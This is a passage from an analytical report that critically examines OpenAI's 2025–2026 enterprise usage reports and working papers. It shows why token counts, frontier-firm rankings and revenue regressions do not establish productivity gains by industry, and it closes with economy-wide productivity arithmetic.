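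Staff in data science, engineering and communications reported the most time saved per day, at 60 to 80 minutes, while accounting and finance staff reported the most time saved per message. The two rankings can differ because the daily saving also depends on how many messages people send. For example, an accountant who sent five messages a day and saved six minutes on each would save 30 minutes, while an engineer who sent 35 and saved two minutes on each would save 70.

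OpenAI also asked about results specific to each department. Among IT workers, 87% reported resolving IT problems faster, and 73% of engineers reported delivering code faster. These percentages count everyone who noticed an improvement, however small, so they don't show that IT departments gained more than engineering teams. In human resources, 75% reported better "employee engagement", which is not a measure of output.

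OpenAI has continued to publish such estimates. In November 2026, it reported that researchers in a summer pilot thought their work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). That is a time saving of almost 50%, more than the average saving on any task in the experiments with lawyers and consultants. The researchers had newer models, so they may really have saved more, but their estimates can't show how much of the difference is due to the models.

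### Growth in customers and messages

OpenAI's December report also compared sectors by the growth and size of the company's own business in each. In a year, the number of customers grew 11-fold in technology, eightfold in healthcare, sevenfold in manufacturing and more than sixfold in the median sector. Professional services, finance and technology were the largest sectors by use.

Growth in customers and messages is not the same as growth in productivity. A hospital counts as a customer from the day it subscribes, before any nurse or doctor has saved time. Message counts don't measure output either, because if a better model answers in one message what used to take three, the count falls while the worker gets more done.

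The German technology site heise online complained in *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* that OpenAI gave large multiples without the starting values. Growth by a factor of 11 could mean a rise from 10 customers to 110 or from 10,000 to 110,000. One of these multiples is a 320-fold rise in the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working through a problem. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only in September 2024, so the starting value was probably tiny.

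heise online judged the report to be little more than advertising. This is somewhat harsh, since OpenAI did publish some totals, including more than 7 million paid workplace seats. The criticism is fair for the sector comparison, though, because OpenAI gave no number of customers for any sector.

Some of the multiples are also hard to reconcile. ChatGPT Enterprise seats grew about ninefold in a year and weekly messages about eightfold, so messages per seat fell by about 11%. Yet OpenAI wrote that the average worker was sending 30% more messages. If "the average worker" means only people who use the tool, the number of users grew about sixfold (8 / 1.3 = 6.2), and the share of seats in use fell by about a third. Companies may have bought seats faster than their staff took up the tool. The growth in seats does not show that use grew as much, and it is even weaker evidence of productivity gains.

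### Heavy users and larger savings

Workers who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits as those who reported saving nothing. Credits are OpenAI's measure of usage, and advanced features consume more of them. People who used ChatGPT for about seven kinds of task also reported saving five times as much time as those who used it for about four. OpenAI concluded that the benefits "scale directly with depth of use". The survey does not establish this, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells usage.

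A programmer might have 20 tasks a week that suit AI, and a receptionist two. If AI saves each of them half an hour per task, the programmer uses it ten times as much and saves ten hours a week, while the receptionist saves one. A chart of such workers would show savings rising steadily with use, because the amount of suitable work determines both. But if the receptionist's manager demanded ten times as many messages to the AI, the receptionist would save no more time, because there are still only two suitable tasks.

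Enthusiasm could have a similar effect, since someone who likes ChatGPT may both use it more and give higher estimates of the time it saves. Credits also complicate the comparison because tools such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use more of them. Heavy credit use may therefore partly reflect software work, and engineers reported above-average savings.

The hospital study, which measured time instead of relying on estimates, had a similar result. Clinicians who used AI scribes in more than half of their visits cut their documentation time three times as much as users overall. But the clinicians chose how often to use the scribe, and those it suited best probably used it most. To find out whether more use causes larger savings, an employer could randomly choose some of its ChatGPT users for extra training and compare their output with that of the others.

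### Six customer stories

OpenAI ended the December report with accounts of six customers, chosen from more than a million. With that many customers, some would have had a good year after buying OpenAI's products even if the products made no difference on average. The accounts show what is possible when things go well at a company, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

The job site Indeed has the strongest evidence because it ran experiments. When its invitations to apply for a job included an AI-written explanation of why the person was a good match, people started 20% more applications than with the site's traditional matching. Interviews and hires rose by 13%. The rise in interviews and hires matters more, since extra applications also make work for employers.

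The example closest to labour productivity comes from the bank BBVA in Mexico, where lawyers must confirm that a company's representative has the authority to sign for it. A chatbot now answers more than 9,000 questions a year from branches about these checks. BBVA moved the equivalent of three full-time staff from answering questions to doing the checks, and it completes over 11,000 checks a year. Three people work roughly 5,300 hours a year, so each question would have taken them about 35 minutes, which is plausible for a legal query. The increase in output is unknown because OpenAI does not report how many checks the bank completed before.

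At the home improvement chain Lowe's, online visitors who consult the AI adviser are more than twice as likely to buy something. Many of them probably asked about a product because they already meant to buy it. The health insurer Oscar Health reports that its chatbots answer 58% of questions about benefits instantly. Intercom, which sells customer service software, reports that its voice agent resolves 53% of calls without a person. The two companies' figures measure how much work the systems take on, but not staff hours saved or customer satisfaction. The drug company Moderna reports that one step in planning a new product shrank from weeks to hours "in some cases", but gives no average.

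### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left over limits on what they could publish. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. According to eWeek's summary of the story, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about harms such as job losses. Gizmodo added that Chatterji, the chief economist, reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for political damage control.

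OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team analyzes disruption as well as benefits. In an internal message, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it also had to take responsibility for outcomes because it both studies AI and releases it.

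The outside evidence for the accusation is thin, consisting of one farewell message and anonymous accounts. Cunningham left before the December report came out, so the complaint was not about that report. No one has shown that OpenAI published a false number. The accusation concerns what the company leaves out, and the December report does leave out an important figure, the number of workers in one of its charts who reported saving no time.

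The research team later wrote in OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"* that its role is to measure and inform but "not overclaim", and that a small team inside an AI company can't be the only source of answers.

### Access for outside economists

The Economic Research Exchange, which OpenAI opened in June 2026, could provide some of the independent evidence that the surveys lack. In its call for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered each project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to usage data under a confidentiality agreement, but ruled out sharing users' conversations. The suggested topics include public-sector productivity and whether time saved on tasks leads to lasting gains. OpenAI encouraged studies designed to identify causes instead of correlations.

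OpenAI's website lists 19 researchers in 14 teams in the first group. Federico Huneeus and Felix Tintelnot of Duke University will study how AI spreads through networks of companies that buy from and sell to one another, according to La Tercera's *Chileno es seleccionado por OpenAI para medir el impacto económico*. Such a study could show whether one company's gain also helps its customers, which a survey of individual workers can't show.

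Researchers keep control of the design and analysis, but they must share interim findings with OpenAI and publish through its review process, which covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The published terms do not explicitly give OpenAI a veto or researchers the right to publish if it objects. A good test of the programme will be whether it produces papers with disappointing results.

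Economists can also work without such an agreement, though with less detailed data. In October 2026, OpenAI released *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) with data that anyone can download on consumers' use of ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. The Exchange's shortest projects run for two to six months from selection at the end of July, so the first should finish by early 2027.

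## What OpenAI's 2026 usage records show by industry

On 12 August 2026 OpenAI published two documents about the organisations that buy its products. *Enterprise signals* is a short report for business leaders that compares heavy users with ordinary ones. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper that links ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to job titles and, for some listed US companies, to financial results.

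Both documents are based on usage records, which avoid the guesswork in OpenAI's December 2025 survey but don't measure productivity. In these records, AI use differs greatly between companies and less between industries. Only the working paper compares AI use with revenue, and its results can't establish whether AI raises revenue.

### Frontier firms and typical firms

Each month, OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens (the units of text a model produces) per active user. Frontier firms are the top 10%, and typical firms are those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. In June 2026, frontier firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

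In information and technology, frontier firms generated 11.7 times as many tokens per user as typical firms, the largest gap of any industry. The gap was smallest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. The differences between industries come mainly from frontier firms, because typical firms used similar amounts in every industry and their use grew by a factor of only 1.9 to 2.8 over the past year. If typical firms in information and technology and in manufacturing used the same amount, frontier firms in the former would generate about 2.2 times as many tokens per user as those in the latter (11.7 / 5.3).

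OpenAI's figures don't establish its conclusion that the most advanced firms are "pulling away", though it may be true, because OpenAI regroups the firms every month. If ten companies took turns running a large software project with AI agents, one company each month, the top tenth would be far ahead of the middle every month, even though all ten companies would use the same amount of AI over the ten months. To show that particular firms are pulling away, OpenAI would have to follow the same firms over time.

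Dividing by active users also affects who counts as a frontier firm. In the invented example below, both companies have 1,000 employees.

| Company | Active users | Tokens per active user | Tokens per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where a few engineers run agents | 20 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| B, where most staff use a chatbot | 800 | 10,000 | 8,000 |

Company A looks ten times as advanced as company B by OpenAI's measure, although B uses four times as many tokens for its size. A company could move up the ranking by taking ChatGPT away from its occasional users.

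### Tokens as a measure of work

OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one, but considers them a useful proxy for how much work employees ask AI to do. A more basic problem for measuring productivity is that tokens are something a company buys, like electricity, rather than output or hours worked. If two insurers settle the same number of claims with the same staff, their labour productivity is equal, even if one uses 8.3 times as many tokens and has a larger bill.

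Token counts also rise when people switch from chatbots to agents such as Codex, which carry out tasks of several steps. In June, Codex generated 64% of enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output. But relatively few people were using it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that only 17.3% of active users in organisations had used Codex in the previous 28 days, while it produced 63.3% of the tokens. Codex users therefore generated about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average active user did with ChatGPT:

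(63.3 / 17.3) / (36.7 / 100) ≈ 10.

At that rate, a firm where 73% of users had adopted Codex would generate 8.3 times as many tokens per user as one where everyone only chatted (1 + 0.73 × 10 = 8.3). This is only an illustration, because typical firms have some Codex users too, but much of the gap could come from differences in which product people use.

The number of tokens people generate can grow much faster than the amount of work they do, and OpenAI's own staff are a good example. The median employee in a legal role there generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but it is very unlikely that OpenAI's lawyers did 13 times as much legal work. The median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens over the same period.

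Johnston and colleagues also had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated to need more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This is a more informative measure of work than a token count, but it is based on what people asked for, and some of the results may have been useless. The sample consisted of personal accounts, so it can't be broken down by industry.

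OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, an earlier edition of its business report published in May 2026, put the gap at 3.5 times, up from 2 times in April 2025. That figure isn't directly comparable with the later edition's, which is more than twice as large, because in May OpenAI defined frontier firms as those at the 95th percentile of usage instead of the top 10%.

According to the May edition, the number of messages accounted for only 36% of the gap, and OpenAI attributes the rest to richer and more complex use. If OpenAI divided the gap in proportional terms, workers at frontier firms sent about 1.6 times as many messages, and each message produced about 2.2 times as many tokens (1.57 × 2.23 = 3.5). More tokens per message could come from harder work or from longer answers to the same questions.

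In one customer story in the May edition, Cisco, which makes networking equipment, reported that Codex saved its engineers more than 1,500 hours a month. At 160 hours per person, that is the monthly working time of nine or ten people, a real but small gain for a company of Cisco's size.

### Industry rankings

*Enterprise signals* ranks eight industries on four measures. Adoption presumably means how widely an industry's customers use a product, and intensity means how much they use it. Companies use the API to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

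| Industry | ChatGPT adoption | ChatGPT intensity | Codex adoption | API intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Finance and insurance | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Information | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Construction | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Manufacturing | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Health care and social assistance | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
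| Retail trade | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Almost any industry can rank high or low, depending on the measure. Finance is second in ChatGPT adoption but last in intensity. Retail is last in ChatGPT adoption and second in API use, perhaps because shops build chatbots for their customers. OpenAI says there is no single leaderboard. It writes that manufacturing ranks last in Codex and API use, but its table puts construction last in both.

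The ranks also don't show how far apart the industries are, and OpenAI gives no underlying values. The eighth industry might use half as much as the first, or 2% less. Some positions are already changing. For example, construction has moved up two places in ChatGPT intensity.

The ranking can't confirm the July 2025 list of five fields. The ranking omits government, education and customer support. Law and consulting belong to professional, scientific and technical services, which leads in Codex and API use. But under the standard US classification, that group also includes firms that write software for other companies, so its lead may come more from programmers than from lawyers.

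### The 108-fold growth among legal users

*Enterprise signals* reports that the number of legal staff at enterprise customers who use Codex each week had grown 108-fold since February. The increase was 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, 26-fold in marketing and 5-fold in engineering. As with the multiples in its December 2025 report, OpenAI gives no starting numbers, so the comparison means little.

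Johnston and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the February base. In June, Codex produced only 1.9% of the tokens of the average legal user in organisations outside OpenAI. If lawyers who used Codex got half their tokens from it, about 3.8% of legal users were using it. Dividing by 108 gives 0.035% for February, or about one legal user in 2,800. The true number depends on how heavily those lawyers used Codex and how many new legal users joined between February and June, but the base was almost certainly tiny.

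The same paper shows that a few lawyers used Codex heavily. Codex accounted for 17.6% of all tokens generated by legal users, but 1.9% of the average legal user's tokens. The first figure is higher because it gives more weight to people who generate more tokens. Most lawyers at OpenAI's business customers, then, still used AI mainly as a chatbot in June 2026.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of people in organisations who used Codex mainly for work other than software development rose 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. Within OpenAI, the number rose only 12-fold, which the company attributes to a higher starting point. Comparisons of growth between lawyers and engineers also depend on where each group started.

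People outside technical departments also use agents for a good deal of technical work. In a sample of more than 10 million enterprise messages, coding and operating computer systems or agents made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. Among designers, coding alone accounted for almost 60%, so growth in the number of designers using Codex does not necessarily mean that they are using it for more design work.

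### How tasks differ by industry

The working paper covers an earlier period than *Enterprise signals* and mostly a different product. Its records end in March 2026, when ChatGPT still generated the vast majority of tokens in the enterprise accounts studied. Chatterji and colleagues used several samples, which are easy to confuse.

| Sample | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with known industry and job titles | 1,764 organisations, 17.4 million messages | Who uses ChatGPT, and how much |
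| Those with classified messages | 973 organisations, 8.7 million messages | What people use it for |
| Listed US companies with linked usage | 417 companies, 521 company-years | Which companies use it more |
| Listed US companies without ChatGPT Enterprise | 11,784 companies | Comparison with adopters |

The researchers measured use six months after each organisation adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. This keeps long-standing customers from looking more advanced merely because their staff have had more time to learn. It also excludes organisations that had not yet reached six months or had stopped using the product by then. For the listed companies, the researchers drew a random sample of customers to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information.

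An automated classifier assigned each message to one of 60 kinds of task. More than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half sought help with technical or digital work. Both kinds of task, along with drafting messages, were among the most common in every major industry.

Use for specialised tasks varied more by industry. Finance and insurance staff were much more likely than others to use ChatGPT for financial and tax questions, and market research was also especially common among them. Sales and marketing tasks were more common in retail, information and the arts than in manufacturing.

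These differences shrink when the researchers count messages instead of people. Suppose every accountant at a bank sends 40 messages a week, two of them about tax. Then 100% of the accountants use ChatGPT for tax, but tax makes up only 5% of their messages. Counting people shows how widely a use has spread, even when most messages are about something else. Neither count shows which task saves the most time, since one tax question could replace an hour of reading.

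Even so, most industries seem to use ChatGPT largely for the same writing and technical help, which affects how to read the sector figures OpenAI published in 2025. If so, an industry's gain may depend more on how much of this work its staff do than on how well AI handles its speciality. A trial on legal memos would then be a poor guide to the gains at a law firm that mostly uses ChatGPT for emails.

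Differences in seniority also make industry averages harder to interpret. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same organisation, while executives sent fewer. OpenAI suggests that younger workers may have a comparative advantage in using AI, but they may also just do more of the drafting that ChatGPT helps with. An industry with many junior staff could therefore send more messages per user without being any better at using AI.

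In September, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) added that workers come to use AI regularly for some tasks outside their usual occupation. Jobs may broaden in this way while their titles stay the same, which would make comparisons by job title less reliable over time.

### Which companies adopt ChatGPT Enterprise

Listed companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were already much larger than others. The table compares the medians for 2024.

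| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Other listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |
| Research and development | $113 million | $10 million |

Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt in a given year. A company with 2.7 times the revenue per employee of a similar company was also more likely to adopt, but only by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. Companies that relied heavily on buildings and machinery were generally less likely to adopt.

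The researchers also found more adoption among companies that had previously spent heavily on administration, sales and research. They take this as a sign that AI requires management skill and other organisational strengths. That is plausible, but such companies may simply employ more office workers, who have more use for ChatGPT. When the researchers excluded technology and research-intensive industries, the association with administrative and sales spending was no longer statistically significant.

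*From assistance to execution* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the two documents, states that adopters had "stronger financial measures" than other companies. The measures it lists are assets, number of employees and research spending, which mostly reflect size, and a large company is not necessarily productive.

Adopters' head start makes it harder to measure the effects of AI. If companies with ChatGPT Enterprise earned more per employee in 2027 than companies without it, part of the difference would have existed before they bought it. "Other listed companies" may also use AI from another supplier, so comparing the two groups does not separate companies that use AI from those that do not.

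### Revenue per employee and the use of AI

Chatterji and colleagues then asked whether, among adopters, companies with more revenue per employee used ChatGPT more. They estimated this relationship with a regression that held constant assets and physical capital per employee, number of employees, industry and year. The revenue figures come from the financial year before the one in which they measured use.

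| Measure of weekly use | Coefficient on revenue per employee | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per employee | 0.062 | 0.044 | −0.02 to 0.15 |
| Active users per employee | 0.006 | 0.007 | −0.01 to 0.02 |
| Output tokens per employee | 0.036 | 0.094 | −0.15 to 0.22 |
| Messages per active user | −0.014 | 0.021 | −0.06 to 0.03 |

The standard error describes how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample by chance. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so for tokens it is

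0.036 ± 1.96 × 0.094, or about −0.15 to 0.22.

Revenue and tokens are both in logarithms, so the coefficient is roughly the percentage change in tokens per employee for each 1% change in revenue per employee. A company with twice the revenue per employee of another would generate about 2.5% more tokens per employee (2^0.036 ≈ 1.025), but the interval runs from about 10% fewer tokens to 16% more.

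All four intervals include zero, so the data provide no clear evidence that richer companies use ChatGPT more once they have it. They also don't show that the two are unrelated. The token estimate, based on 396 observations, can rule out a strong relationship, such as tokens doubling when revenue per employee doubles, but not a modest one in either direction.

The number of employees was much more clearly associated with tokens per employee, with a coefficient of −0.667 and a standard error of 0.048. A company with twice as many employees generated about 37% fewer tokens per employee but about 26% more in total (2 × 0.63 = 1.26). Large companies may buy ChatGPT for only some departments, or may take longer to get all their employees using it.

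These results don't show whether AI raises revenue, because the regression uses companies' revenue per employee in 2024 to predict their token use in 2025. For example, it can test whether a company that earned $600,000 per employee in 2024 used more tokens the next year than one that earned $300,000. Revenue from 2026 is not in the regression, so the result would be the same whether those tokens raised the first company's 2026 revenue by 10% or were a complete waste of money.

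One more favourable chart in the working paper shows that companies using ChatGPT heavily tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee in 2025, even after adjusting for industry and size. But the comparison can't show how much of this difference AI caused. Successful companies may use more AI because they have more money to spend on new tools, or more staff whose work suits those tools.

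In an independent study, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared revenue per employee at different levels of AI adoption from 2016 to 2025. Companies with deeper adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The researchers suggest that the gains may not have appeared yet, or that outside the technology sector, AI may appeal most to companies whose staff are less productive. If the second explanation is right, a simple comparison would make AI look less useful than it is.

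OpenAI could run a better test by treating its customers' different adoption dates as a staggered rollout, as in the study of customer support. The results might still be inconclusive, because ordinary fluctuations in sales could easily hide a 1% or 2% productivity gain from AI in a sample of about 400 companies. Revenue per employee is also an imperfect substitute for output per hour. It rises when a company raises its prices or hands work to contractors, even if nobody works any faster.

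### Fortune's criticism and its correction

Forlini (2026) pointed out in a Fortune newsletter, *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, that the regression showed no statistically significant link between revenue per employee and AI use. Fortune later corrected the article to clarify that the revenue figures came from before employees began using ChatGPT.

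The correction matters because without it readers could conclude that companies had used AI and earned nothing from it. However, it is slightly too broad. The 417 companies contributed 521 company-years, so about 100 of these were at least a company's second year with the product. In those cases, staff already had ChatGPT during the previous year, when the revenue used in the regression was earned. This does not change what the regression can show, because it still tests revenue as a possible reason for use, not as a result of it.

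Forlini's main complaint still holds after the correction. Forlini asks why OpenAI did not track revenue after adoption, which is what a company deciding whether to buy ChatGPT would most like to know. A reasonable answer is that little time had passed and the data were noisy, but the paper could have reported an inconclusive estimate. Chatterji told Semafor that measuring the return on AI spending is "frankly difficult to do" (Capelouto, 2026, *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*).

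Chatterji and colleagues write that their task results "do not measure downstream work products, productivity effects, or changes in organizational routines". They also warn against equating rapid adoption with an immediate transformation of productivity. *Enterprise signals* is much less cautious. In it, OpenAI advises companies on how to close the gap with frontier firms, advice that assumes heavier use is better.

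Forlini also pointed out who wrote the paper. Three of its five authors work for OpenAI. According to a note on the first page, the other two, David Holtz of Columbia Business School and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School, contributed as paid contractors. Both worked on the Codex paper on the same terms. Neither paper is therefore independent academic research, even though academics helped write both.

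There is no sign that the payments distorted the published numbers, and a company that wanted only good news would probably have left out the regression. The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the results, because OpenAI owns the underlying records. They also can't tell which other analyses the team ran.

Forlini also noticed that total tokens in the paper's growth chart barely changed between October and December 2025, then rose steeply in early 2026. From June 2025 to March 2026 they grew about sevenfold, and about fourfold among companies that were already customers in June. If June's total is 1, those companies added 3 of the 6 units of growth, or about half. Use rose at the same time among companies that had adopted in different quarters, so the cause was probably something that affected them all, such as better models, rather than experience gained within each company.

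### Europe and the most capable models

In October 2026 OpenAI applied the same measures to the European Union. TechRadar's *The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic* reports that agents produced 55% of the output tokens for OpenAI's business customers there. Companies in the EU made up about 10% of frontier firms worldwide, compared with 65% for North America. Press accounts of the report give figures by country but not by industry.

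The 55% figure does not support TechRadar's conclusion that companies that use agents are "producing more output" than those that don't. It compares the tokens from two kinds of tool and does not measure what companies make or sell. Agents that write millions of tokens of discarded code would also raise the figure.

The Tribune (2026) reported national figures ranging from 22% in Slovenia to 85% in Lithuania. In small countries, a few heavy users could account for much of a difference like this. For example, if 100 people each generate one unit of tokens with ChatGPT, and ten of them each generate another 40 units with an agent, the agent's share is 80% (400 / 500), although 90% of the users have never tried it.

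The number of people using agents each week at small and medium-sized businesses in the EU rose 8.1-fold between May and early October. OpenAI counted organisations with up to 200 users as small or medium-sized, according to Adnkronos' *IA agentica nell'Unione Europea, crescono le PMI ma resta il divario*, so a large manufacturer that bought ChatGPT for 150 of its staff may count as small or medium-sized. The growth figure again comes without a starting number. Much of the growth followed the July introduction of ChatGPT Work, which offers agents to people who do not write software.

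In December, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* examined which models business customers choose. "Frontier" here means the most capable reasoning models, not the heaviest customers. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for these models and 1.4-fold for all models, so the frontier models' share of requests rose about 2.5-fold (3.5 / 1.4).

This is better evidence of value than a rise in tokens, provided that users chose the models themselves, because people who switch to a slower or more expensive model presumably expect better results. But if OpenAI changed the default model or made the better ones easier to reach, requests would have shifted whether or not users expected better results.

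Technical staff used the most capable models more than administrative or sales staff did, but at least some of the differences were modest. The share of messages that research departments sent to these models was only 1.18 times the average for all business users. The gap in tokens between frontier and typical firms was far larger.

OpenAI also tested whether departments turned more to a new model when it was better at their kind of work. It compared each department's growth in use with the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 on GDPval, its benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. The correlation was 0.34, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in improvement would account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 15% of the time. OpenAI suggests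 that benchmarks may help forecast usage, which is possible, but this result is weak evidence for it.

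## Whether the gains appear in industry statistics

US labour productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the years before the pandemic, and industries where more firms use AI have tended to improve faster than others. Neither trend shows that AI is responsible. Most estimates put AI's contribution so far at about 1% in total or less, which is small enough for ordinary data revisions to obscure. Gains in OpenAI's five fields are also hard to find in industry statistics, which measure government and education poorly and split customer support across many industries.

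### The arithmetic from task to sector

A rough rule connects a gain on some tasks to the gain for a whole company or sector:

gain ≈ share of labour cost in the affected work × share of those workers who use AI × gain per user.

Take a retailer whose support staff account for 10% of its labour cost. If half of them use an AI assistant and each becomes 14% more productive, as in the customer support study, the retailer gains

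0.10 × 0.50 × 0.14 = 0.007, or 0.7%.

The rule overstates the gain slightly if the retailer does the same work with less labour. The assisted half of the support work then takes 4.4% of the old labour cost instead of 5% (5 / 1.14 = 4.4), which saves 0.6% of that cost.

The share of workers who use AI is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because survey results differ. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, collects several. Gallup found that 50% of US workers had used AI at work by late 2025, but only 13% used it daily. If only 13% of the support staff used the assistant, the retailer's gain would fall from 0.7% to 0.18%.

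Surveys of employers differ even more. The Census Bureau found that about 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, nearly all of them small. McKinsey's respondents are mostly large corporations and aren't chosen at random. Neither figure fits the rule, because the rule uses the share of workers who use AI and these surveys measure the share of firms. If the 17% of firms that use AI employ half of all workers, and a quarter of their staff use it, then 12.5% of workers use AI.

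Economists use a similar multiplication for whole economies, but they also multiply by labour's share of output to estimate the gain in total factor productivity, which accounts for capital as well as labour. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs behind Acemoglu's cautious forecast with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year.

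| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Experiments like those with lawyers and consultants help to estimate only the average cost saving, which accounts for a factor of 1.5 in a tenfold disagreement. The first two inputs account for a factor of 6.5, so even a perfect study of how much faster AI makes lawyers would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. In 2026 Anton Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula with three scenarios and got gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over the six years to 2030.

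*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article by an Oxford academic in The Korea Times, applies the same reasoning to sectors. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the US economy, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by "only 20 percent". The arithmetic is right if customers want twice as much of what these sectors sell, but 20% is a large gain. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, which is more than US labour productivity grew in a typical year between 2007 and 2019.

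### Why the result may be smaller or larger

The rule assumes that all the time AI frees turns into output. Some of it won't, either because workers have nothing useful to do with it or because another step in the process holds them up. Suppose an insurer's clerks prepare 100 claims a day for a manager who can approve at most 100. If AI lets the clerks prepare 114, the insurer still settles 100, unless it moves a clerk to approvals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, points out that two people still take as long to schedule and attend a meeting as they did four years ago.

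Checking AI output also takes time. If AI saves a lawyer 20 minutes on a draft and a partner spends eight extra minutes looking for invented cases, the firm saves 12 minutes. The firm may still lose money, because the partner's time costs more.

But the rule leaves out gains that don't come from doing existing work faster. The online retailer whose chatbot raised spending by 16.3% had offered those shoppers no live help before, so there was no working time to save. Companies can also gain by reorganising around a new tool. Electricity raised factory productivity substantially only after owners had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades.

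Baily and colleagues think generative AI could have effects of this kind. They distinguish ordinary inventions, which stop adding to growth once everyone has them, from general purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. They find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general purpose technology and that it makes research cheaper, which would raise growth for longer. Their case rests largely on the technology's characteristics and how fast it is spreading. This is a good reason to expect larger gains later, but it isn't enough to estimate their size.

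McKinsey forecasts that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 2023 and 2040, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. SmartBrief adds that companies have to redesign work to get these gains, or the hours saved will go to meetings and email.

### Gains that follow a period of investment

Productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. Learning to use a new technology takes working hours, and the statistics count those hours but not most of what people learn. If a company with 100 staff has ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI, output might fall by 10% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10%. If all 100 return to their usual jobs the next year and produce 15% more than they did at the start, measured productivity rises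 by 28% that year (1.15 / 0.90 = 1.28). A study of only the second year would therefore report nearly twice the true gain, and a study of only the first would report a loss.

Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports that Furman, the Harvard economist who was to work with OpenAI on its research agenda, divides companies into three groups. Some have hired people to explore AI but have seen few results so far, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not begun to use it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and have gained a lot. If this is right, today's average gain is a poor predictor of the eventual one.

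The history of earlier technologies suggests that AI's gains could take years to appear in industry statistics. Aakash Kalyani, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told Lichtenberg that technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms. Computers were common long before their effects appeared in productivity figures in the late 1990s. AI may well spread faster, since companies can start using it without rebuilding a factory.

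The J-curve is hard to test because it can explain almost any disappointing result. If productivity doesn't rise, AI may be about to raise it, or it may not be worth much to most companies. One way to tell would be to track the companies that invested first, because they should reach the rising part of the curve before others.

### How statisticians measure an industry's output

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) explains the usual way to measure an industry's productivity. Statisticians divide the industry's sales by an index of its prices to remove inflation, then compare the result with the hours everyone in the industry worked. For some industries, they count physical quantities instead of using sales. The bureau warns that the productivity figure reflects many influences, including new equipment, better management and services bought from other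 companies.

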